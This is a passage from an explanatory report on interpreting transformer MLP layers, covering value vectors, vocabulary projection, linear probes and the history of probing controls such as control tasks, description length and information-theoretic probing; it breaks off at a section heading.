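# MLP value vectors and linear probes as tools for predicting what a language model will do

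## What an MLP layer computes and what a linear probe measures

Interpretability researchers use MLP value vectors and linear probes to help explain a neural network's outputs from its internal computations. A value vector is a row of weights inside a language model that raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others. A linear probe is a small, separate classifier trained on the model's internal numbers to predict a label such as "toxic" or "correct". Researchers can use the direction a probe learns to pick out a few value vectors from the hundreds of thousands that a model may contain. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) searched in this way for the vectors behind toxic text. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched for those involved when a model checks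 its own arithmetic. Neither method settles whether a successful probe has revealed something about the model or only about the probe and its training data.

A value vector is the same for every prompt once training ends, so it can't by itself predict anything about a particular input. The model multiplies the vector by a number, its activation, before adding it to the layer's output. The activation can be used for prediction because it varies with the input.

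### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector passes from layer to layer, and every layer adds its output to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also "feed-forward layer") then processes each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the two steps as

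x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model's final word scores can be split the same way, with one term for each vector in the sum. This makes it possible to calculate how much a single component contributed to a word's score. Most models also rescale the residual stream before each component takes it as input (layer normalisation), but the formulas here omit that step, as is usual in the literature.

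The MLP layer is itself a sum. In its original form it has two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed to treat the rows of these matrices as pairs of keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x·kᵢ)

Each i is one neuron. The layer takes the dot product of the residual stream x with the neuron's key vector kᵢ, which is large when the two point the same way. The function σ turns this dot product into the activation mᵢ. In the simplest case σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer then multiplies each neuron's value vector vᵢ by its activation and adds up the results. GPT-2 medium, in which Lee, Bai and colleagues studied toxicity, has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons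 each, so it has 98,304 value vectors, each 1,024 numbers long. Geva and colleagues calculate that MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

The layer is worth splitting up neuron by neuron because the nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately. Without σ, one could rotate the hidden units in any way, undo the rotation in the next matrix and get exactly the same output, so there would be no reason to expect any single neuron to be meaningful. With σ, an arbitrary rotation can't generally be undone this way. Ferrando and colleagues give this as a reason to think individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful than arbitrary directions among the hidden units. That is a reason to examine neurons first, but it doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful.

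From here on, "key vector" means the input weights of an MLP neuron, which are separate from its value vector. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) both use "key" for the neuron's activation, the number that Geva and colleagues called the memory coefficient. This report calls that number the activation. Attention heads also have keys and values, but these are unrelated to those of the MLP layer.

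### Gated layers and negative activations

Most recent open models use a different MLP layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested a family of layers in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, a gate vector and an "up" vector, and the activation is a product:

mᵢ = σ(gateᵢ·x)(upᵢ·x)

The rest of the sum stays as it was. In the common version, SwiGLU, σ is the function SiLU (also called Swish), which multiplies z by sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the third weight matrix from making the model larger. SwiGLU still fit held-out text better than ReLU, with a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 (lower is better). He offered no explanation for the improvement. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), gated layers are now standard in open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, including the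 Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

The important change for interpreting a value vector is that its activation can be negative. Under ReLU an activation is zero or positive, so the layer can only add a value vector or leave it out. A gated neuron can also subtract it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. If the gate term is strongly positive and the up term is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative. If the gate term is slightly below zero and the up term is positive, the activation is weakly negative, because SiLU returns a small negative number (never lower than about −0.28) where ReLU would return zero.

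Both cases are common enough to matter. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes activations that cluster tightly around zero with long tails on both sides, and finds that the large ones fall into two groups of roughly equal frequency, both with a positive gate. Weak negative values also matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) tested this by flipping the sign of the negative activations in the 2% of neurons that ranked highest on a statistical measure, the Wasserstein distance. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Flipping the sign did more damage than removing the negative signal altogether, so the sign itself carries information in those neurons. Because the test covered only a selected group, it does not show that every neuron depends on the sign so heavily.

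The gated formula also has a symmetry, as Gerstner and Schütze point out. Reversing the signs of both a neuron's up vector and its value vector does not change the neuron's output. Whether a value vector points towards "success" or towards "failed" is therefore partly an accident of training, and you need the input weights as well as the value vector to tell which of the two the neuron promotes and when.

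### Reading a vector as words

To choose the next token, the model takes the dot product of the final residual stream with an output embedding, one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so one can multiply it by the output embeddings directly and see which tokens come out on top. This is vocabulary projection. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derive it from the fact that the projection is linear. If eₜ is the output embedding of token t, then adding one neuron's contribution to the residual stream gives

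eₜ·(x + mᵢvᵢ) = eₜ·x + mᵢ(eₜ·vᵢ)

The logit of t changes by mᵢ times eₜ·vᵢ. The factor eₜ·vᵢ is a static score, computed from the weights without running the model, while mᵢ depends on the input and is the same for all tokens. A positive product raises the token's logit and a negative one lowers it, but only the differences between tokens matter, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The static scores rank the whole vocabulary, and people can often recognise a theme among the top-ranked tokens.

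Geva and colleagues noted in 2020 that the token ranking does not depend on the size of the activation. This holds for the ReLU model they studied because its activations cannot be negative. A negative activation reverses the ranking and raises the scores of the tokens at the bottom.

The logit lens applies the same projection to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model had to predict the next token from there. Running it at every layer shows where a word becomes the top prediction. Both techniques assume that vectors in the middle of the model use the same coordinates as vectors at its end. Zhang and colleagues consider this often true of the residual stream, but less reliable for the parts inside a layer or for models whose representations rotate from layer to layer. Vocabulary projection also leaves out every indirect effect, because the list of promoted words doesn't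 show what later layers do with the changed residual stream.

### Linear probes

A linear probe needs labelled examples, for instance comments that people have marked as toxic or harmless. The researcher runs each text through the model, whose weights stay frozen, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer. This gives one vector per token, so there is a further choice between taking the vector at one position, such as the last token, and averaging over all of them. The probe is then a direction w and a constant b, fitted so that

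P(label = 1 | x) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

comes as close as possible to the labels. Geometrically it is a flat boundary through the space of residual streams, with w pointing straight across it.

Many papers write the probe as softmax(Wx), with one row of W for each label. For two labels this is the same classifier, with w equal to the difference between the two rows. Adding the same vector to both rows changes no prediction, so the data determine only the difference between the rows. This matters for studies that compare value vectors with each row separately, as Lee, Sun and colleagues do.

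Researchers test a probe on examples held out from training. Accuracy is the share of these examples that the probe labels correctly. If 95 out of 100 texts are harmless, however, a probe that labels every text harmless is 95% accurate but detects no harmful texts. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

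The direction w is in the same space as the value vectors, so we can measure how closely they align. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Ranking all value vectors by their cosine with w gives a shortlist for any w, even one chosen at random. If the 98,304 value vectors of GPT-2 medium pointed in random directions, a typical cosine would be about 0.03 in size and the highest would be about 0.14. A high rank is therefore informative only when the cosine is well above the level expected by chance, or when some independent check supports it.

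Interventions on the running model provide such checks. Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one recorded in another run or another model. Steering tries to shift the output by adding a multiple of a direction, often w itself, to the residual stream or subtracting it.

### A worked example

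Suppose a model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, with output embeddings (0, 1) for "success", (0, −1) for "failed" and (1, 0) for "the". It has one ungated MLP layer with two neurons. The first neuron's value vector is (0, 1), and projecting it onto the vocabulary gives "success" a score of 1, "failed" −1 and "the" 0. The second neuron's value vector is (0, −2), which gives the same tokens scores of −2, 2 and 0. We can call these the "success" and "failed" neurons, after their top tokens. The input is x = (1, 2) and the probe direction is w = (0, 1).

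| | "success" neuron | "failed" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Key vector | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Match with x | 1 | −1 |
| Activation with ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Activation with SiLU | 0.731 | −0.269 |
| Value vector | (0, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Contribution with SiLU | (0, 0.731) | (0, 0.538) |
| Cosine with w | 1 | −1 |

With ReLU, the "failed" neuron has an activation of zero and the layer's output is (0, 1). With SiLU, the neuron's activation is negative, which reverses its value vector so that it promotes "success", and the output is (0, 1.269). Lee, Sun and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain one of their ablation results in a real model.

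Under the logit lens, the probability of "success" rises from 0.72 before the layer to 0.88 after it with ReLU, or 0.91 with SiLU. Ablating the "failed" neuron in the SiLU version lowers this to 0.85, a drop that a reader would not expect from the neuron's list of promoted words alone. In a gated layer, this reversed effect would also require a positive up term.

If the input changes to (−1, 2), the two neurons exchange activations, and the SiLU layer's output becomes (0, −1.731), a push towards "failed". The cosines in the last row of the table stay at 1 and −1 because they are computed from the weights and the probe direction, not the input. They also don't reflect vector length. The "failed" vector is twice as long as the other, so it moves the residual stream twice as far for the same activation.

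In this toy model, w is also the direction that separates "success" from "failed" in the output, so the probe's prediction always matches the model's. In a real model the two directions may differ, and a probe can score well and still mislead in three ways. It may have learned the task itself from its training examples, if its input is rich enough. It may respond to something that only correlates with the label in its data, such as a text's topic or length. Or it may detect information in the residual stream that the model doesn't use to produce its output.

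## Early probing work and its controls, 2016 to 2022

Almost since probing began, researchers have worried that a probe may learn its task from the training examples. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties of words from their embeddings. A year later, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" for linear classifiers trained on the layers of image-recognition networks. They trained a separate probe at every layer to predict the image's class, and compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once.

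In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block, with an improvement at almost every step. Each layer works only from the output of earlier layers, so it can't add information about the image. Alain and Bengio argued that the error falls because deeper layers put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

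In the same paper, Alain and Bengio reported that probes could score well even on an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. They also warned that a probe with too many input features could fit random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless, so for one large network they gave each probe only 1,000 randomly chosen features.

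Language researchers also found that a probe could score well without any help from the model's training. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman found that probes for each word's part of speech were almost as accurate on untrained recurrent networks as on trained ones, as Hewitt and Liang recount in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). An accuracy of 97% therefore meant little without a probe on an untrained network for comparison.

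### How many examples a plane can separate

A short calculation shows when a linear probe can memorise its training set outright. A probe on vectors of d numbers has d weights and a constant b, so it has d + 1 adjustable numbers. Give each training example a target tᵢ of +1 or −1, chosen in any way at all, and require that

w·xᵢ + b = tᵢ for every example i

With d + 1 examples, this is a system of d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. It has exactly one solution if the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the full dimension. With fewer examples it has infinitely many solutions. In either case the flat boundary w·x + b = 0 has all the +1 examples on one side and all the −1 examples on the other. In two dimensions, a line can split the corners of a triangle in every possible way, but it can't split the corners of a square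 if one diagonal pair is labeled +1 and the other −1.

A linear probe on a residual stream of 2,048 numbers can fit any labelling of 2,049 examples in general position, including a random one. Perfect accuracy on a training set of that size is therefore no evidence that the residual stream encodes the labelled property. Penalising large weights makes memorisation harder, to a degree that depends on the strength of the penalty.

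Testing on held-out examples exposes this kind of memorisation, because a boundary fitted to coin-flip labels will be right about new examples only half the time. But held-out data doesn't help when the same items appear in both the training and test sets. A probe that has memorised a label for the word "bank" will also be right about "bank" in the test sentences.

It also doesn't help when the probe learns a genuine rule that the model never applies. Suppose a model stores two numbers in separate directions of its residual stream. A linear probe can add them and classify whether the sum is above 10, with perfect accuracy on new examples, even if the model never adds them. More flexible probes can compute much more on their own. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves its whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

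### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed to measure how much a probe can memorise by giving it a task that it could only learn by memorising. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English sentences with 45 tags. The probes read vectors from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks.

To build the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, using the tag frequencies of the real corpus. Every occurrence of the word then received that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" drew "adverb", it was an adverb throughout the training and test sets. They trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and defined

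selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Because each word keeps its tag, the memorised tags are also correct on held-out sentences. If the labels were instead shuffled example by example, memorising them would not help at test time.

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with MLP probes, which are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. MLP probes are separate from the MLP layers of the model under study.

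| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The MLP probes beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 20 points on the task with random tags. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy, so the larger probes had far more capacity than the task needed. Dropout, a common method of restraining probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity. The linear probe was more selective than the MLP probes, but it still got 71.2% of the random tags right.

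The simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy on a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, and an MLP probe reached 92.3%. The MLP probe's selectivity was −0.7, but Hewitt and Liang did not dismiss its gain in accuracy, because the model may store some syntactic information in a form that a simpler probe can't extract.

Measuring selectivity also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so the probe can more easily identify the word and use it to predict the tag. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone may mean choosing the one where the input is easiest to recover. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend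 on their skill as well as on the material.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its way to a high score. Control accuracy also depends on the representation as well as the probe, as the two ELMo layers illustrate. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a sharper example, in which a probe that uses prompts to draw answers out of a language model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. By the selectivity measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random labels, since each random tag is a function of the word, which the representation does encode.

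Belinkov also points out that control tasks work for properties of single words but are hard to apply to whole sentences. Most sentences occur only once in a dataset, so a probe that memorizes their random labels in training can't reuse them at test time.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort it takes a probe to reach its accuracy. In their thought experiment, Alice has the model's vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.01 bits for a confident correct prediction (p = 0.99), one bit for p = 0.5, and 6.6 bits for a confident wrong one (p = 0.01). Since Bob does not start with the trained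 probe, the total must also include the bits needed to send it.

Their online code does this indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe to encode the next block, up to 0.2% of the data. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way, roughly doubling the data each time, until Bob has all the labels:

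L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on all blocks up to i. The total code length is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples. The alternative, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and imprecise weights take fewer bits. It also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need.

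Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with real and random tags, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The online code, however, was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302). On the first contextual layer, the lengths were 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, while sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100. On that layer, the variational code cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Accuracy also depended heavily on the design of the probe. On the word embeddings, it was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten designs tried, but description length was never shorter for them.

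They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random matrices. In part-of-speech tagging, the accuracies were close, at 97.8% for the trained model's first layer and 95.7% for the random one, but the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long. In labelling types of phrase, the code length was 1,149 kilobits for the embeddings alone, 1,081 for the random network and 570 for the trained network. In a test of whether two expressions refer to the same thing, however, the variational code for ELMo's second layer was slightly longer for the trained model (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3), although the online code was shorter for the trained model.

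### Whether a representation can add information

Control tasks and description length both penalise probes that work too hard. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this is a mistake. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation R holds about a label T, the natural measure is their mutual information:

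I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once the representation R is known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but any probe's average cross-entropy loss is at least as large. Subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R contains about the label, and the better the probe predicts, the closer the bound is to the true value. A deliberately weak probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it, so researchers should use the best probe available.

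A model computes R from the sentence S, and processing can't create information, so R can't contain more information than S about the linguistic property T, or I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from R, so I(T; R) can't be smaller either. The two are therefore equal for any model that keeps its inputs distinct, whether or not it has been trained. A perfect probe would measure a fact about language and nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and call the search for syntax in such representations nonsensical under their own definition.

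The same reasoning applies to predicting a model's behaviour. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a perfect classifier that sees only the prompt would predict the answer as well as any probe. A probe can still be useful because the model has already done much of the computation.

The experiments also showed how far real probes are from perfect ones. In eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five languages. In the other six, its estimated advantage was slightly negative, which should be impossible if the word itself can be recovered from BERT's vector. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to finite training data and called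 for a proper definition of how easily information can be extracted.

One such definition had appeared two months earlier. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from encrypted messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans but are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. It limits the observer to a family V of predictors:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

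Each term is now the lowest loss that any predictor in V can reach. If V contains every possible predictor, the resulting quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is the most that a linear probe can reduce the loss compared with guessing from the label frequencies. Processing can increase this quantity, which fits what Alain and Bengio saw in ResNet-50. The drawback is that the result always depends on the choice of V.

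Some of the same researchers soon began to take ease of extraction into account themselves. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) showed that choosing the simplest probe fails as badly as choosing the most accurate one. For simple tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, very simple probes did better on a code that just numbers the words than on BERT's representations. They proposed reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities, and one of their measures of complexity was how well the probe could fit shuffled training labels. They also recommended harder tasks, because BERT's advantage was much clearer when the probe had to reconstruct a sentence's whole grammatical structure.

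*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) made the amount of training data part of its definition of information. It measures what a learner can extract after seeing N examples, so processing can add information and a misleading sample can make the value negative. With very little data, the learner overfitted to BERT's long vectors and did worse than a simple baseline. With unlimited data, the measure approaches usable information, or ordinary mutual information if the learner's family of predictors includes the true distribution.

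In a survey accepted for publication in September 2021, Belinkov considers absolute claims about the quality of a representation hard to defend, but accepts comparisons of how easily a property can be extracted from different representations. He writes that a probe's score depends on the probe, the probing dataset, the model and the model's training data, and that researchers had hardly studied the effect of the probing dataset. He recommends choosing controls to suit the question, and intervening on the model to test whether it uses the information.

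### The controls that recent papers run

The original control task is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech probes, again with one random tag per word. Description length is also still used, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, uses both description length and a control task.

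Several recent papers use a simpler control, shuffling the labels across examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models scored 69% to 91% on a three-way task with real labels and about 33% with shuffled ones. This is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but a weak test of whether the probe learned the task itself. Shuffling removes every link between vectors and labels, including any rule the probe could have learned on its own and any correlate of the label, such as topic. Such a test therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) that its probe detects correctness rather than spurious structure. The paper's results do show that selecting the best layers raises the score. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the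 best layers averaged about 0.56 and one reached 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control closer to Hewitt and Liang's design. Its probes predict success from a model's internal states at different positions in a chain of reasoning, and could do so using position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

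A text-only classifier tests another explanation for a probe's score, that it reflects only surface features of the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one on short character sequences from the input, without using the language model. If the classifier matches the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model has computed anything beyond those features.

Other papers keep the labels and randomise the probe's direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions stay near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer of six models, while its trained probes reach 0.7 or more. Random directions must average 0.5 because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and both directions are equally likely. Only the spread of their scores is informative, and it was narrow in this case. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its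 Prompt* (2026) takes this into account by measuring its results against the spread of each control, using both randomised labels and randomised directions.

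## Reading key and value vectors, 2020 to 2023

A trained probe always raises the question of what its training added. Reading a model's weights directly avoids that question, because there is nothing to train. The idea that MLP weights might be readable in this way grew out of work on attention. An attention head compares the current token's vector with a key for every token in the context. It turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function, and adds up the tokens' values with those weights. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, pointed out that an MLP layer does almost the same thing. With ReLU replaced by softmax and the constant terms dropped, the layer computes

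y = Σ aᵢvᵢ, with a = softmax(x·k₁, …, x·kₙ)

Attention computes its keys and values from the text, whereas these kᵢ and vᵢ are learned weights that stay the same for every text. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built a transformer without MLP layers and gave each attention head a set of such fixed pairs, in addition to the pairs computed from the context. On WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, the model reached a perplexity of 20.6, compared with 24.0 for the best earlier model of similar size. It performed poorly without the fixed pairs.

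This experiment shows that fixed keys and values can replace an MLP layer. Geva and colleagues remarked in December 2020 that it provides little evidence about what an ordinary MLP layer contains. They examined the weights of an unmodified layer. Such a layer has no softmax, so its activations don't have to sum to 1 and many neurons can be strongly active at once. They hypothesized that each key vector responds to a pattern in the preceding text, and that the matching value vector represents the tokens likely to come next.

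### What key vectors respond to

Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, with 4,096 neurons per layer, for a total of 65,536 key vectors. They sampled 160 keys, ten from each layer. For each key, they computed its neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activation. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled a pattern "shallow" if the prefixes shared a surface feature, such as the last word, and "semantic" if they shared a topic.

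The students found at least one pattern for every key vector, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. One key vector in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16.

Geva and colleagues also tested this difference between layers without relying on human judgement. For each of 1,600 key vectors, they took the 50 texts that activated it most strongly, removed one token from each, and measured how the activation changed. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers, as one would expect if lower layers respond to particular words and upper layers to topics.

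The labels are weaker evidence. Only one person labelled each key vector, and there was no comparison with randomly chosen sets of 25 texts. The average of 3.6 patterns also means that many neurons respond to more than one thing, a problem that later work on polysemantic neurons addresses. A typical text activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so an average neuron must be active on at least ten million of the roughly 100 million positions in the training set. A label based on the 25 strongest activations may not describe what a moderate one means.

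### What value vectors predict

Geva and colleagues tested the other half of the hypothesis by projecting every value vector onto the vocabulary and taking the top token. They compared this token with the word that came next in the text that most strongly activated the corresponding neuron. The two agreed close to 0% of the time in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose quickly from layer 11 on, up to 3.5%.

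The vocabulary has about 268,000 tokens, so a random guess would be right about 0.0004% of the time. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, random guessing would produce about 0.015 matches on average, while an agreement rate of 3.5% means about 143 matches. This difference is strong evidence that value vectors in the upper layers carry information about the next token.

A single value vector is not a good predictor of the next token. Even in the best layer, the top token is wrong for more than 96 out of 100 neurons, and each neuron is tested only on the text that suits it best. Random guessing over 268,000 tokens is also a weak baseline. Roughly one word in twenty of English prose is "the", so always guessing "the" might do about as well as the value vectors, although it would give the same answer for every neuron.

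Some value vectors predict the next word better than others, and they can be found without running the model. Geva and colleagues picked the 100 vectors whose projections gave the highest probability to a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, that token was the actual next word in at least one of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most strongly. The token "part" matched the next word in 92% of one vector's texts, while "jail" matched in 4% of another's.

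A model's prediction also depends on many neurons at once. Geva and colleagues took 4,000 texts that the model had not seen in training and compared the top token of each layer's whole output with the top token of each value vector in that layer. In every layer, the output's top token differed from all of the value vectors' top tokens in at least about 68% of cases. The comparison included all 4,096 neurons in a layer, so the share would be the same or higher if it included only active neurons.

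For example, suppose one neuron adds 3 to the logit of "cat" and 2 to that of "dog", and another adds 3 to "fish" and 2 to "dog". Neither neuron has "dog" as its top token, but "dog" has the highest total, with 4 compared to 3 each for "cat" and "fish". When a single neuron did agree with the layer's output, the token was a very common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the text was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store very common patterns, while other predictions require a combination of neurons.

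### From next words to concepts

In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues looked at the whole list of words that a value vector promotes instead of only the first. Their starting point was the effect of one neuron on the probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, so the amount m(eₜ·v) that a neuron adds to the logit of token t becomes a multiplying factor:

exp(eₜ·(x + mv)) = exp(eₜ·x) · exp(m eₜ·v)

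The first factor is the token's unnormalised probability without the neuron, and the second is what the neuron multiplies it by. To get actual probabilities, one divides by the total over all tokens, which the neuron also changes:

p′(t) = p(t) · exp(m eₜ·v) / Σᵤ p(u) exp(m eᵤ·v)

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its factor is above the average factor, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. A positive score is not quite enough, although Geva and colleagues describe it that way. The denominator cancels in the odds between two tokens, so the odds change by the ratio of their factors. With m = 3, a token with a static score of 0.5 gets a factor of about 4.5 and one with a score of −0.2 gets about 0.55, so the odds shift roughly eightfold towards the first. The factors of different neurons multiply, so several moderate contributions can outweigh one large one.

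The derivation leaves out layer normalisation. To see whether this matters, Geva and colleagues normalised GPT-2's value vectors before projecting them. On average, the top 30 tokens with and without normalisation overlapped by 64.5%, compared with about 0% for random vectors.

They then repeated the labelling with value vectors, using the same Wikipedia model and a 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students looked for concepts shared by at least four of a vector's top 30 tokens. They did the same for two controls: random vectors with a similar distribution of values, and the outputs of whole MLP layers.

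| Projected vectors | Tokens in a concept, Wikipedia model (%) | Tokens in a concept, GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1 | 37 |
| Random vectors | 22.7 | 16 |
| Whole layer outputs | 39.4 | 46 |
| Whole layer outputs, without stop words and punctuation | 19.7 | 11.8 |

The concepts included units of measurement, relative pronouns, and food and drink. The results for random vectors show how easily people find patterns in lists of words. The students found no semantic or syntactic concepts in the Wikipedia model's random vectors, so the 22.7% must all be names, which are common in that vocabulary. In GPT-2, semantic concepts covered 24.9% of the tokens for value vectors but only 4% for random ones, a clearer difference than in the totals. Still, almost two-thirds of the top tokens for GPT-2's value vectors fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think the true share of concepts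 is higher, because the students saw rare words and word fragments without context.

Labeling one vector took 8.5 minutes on average. At that rate, labeling the 36,864 value vectors of this small model would take more than 5,000 hours, which is one reason later researchers used a probe to choose which vectors to read.

### How neurons change the leading token

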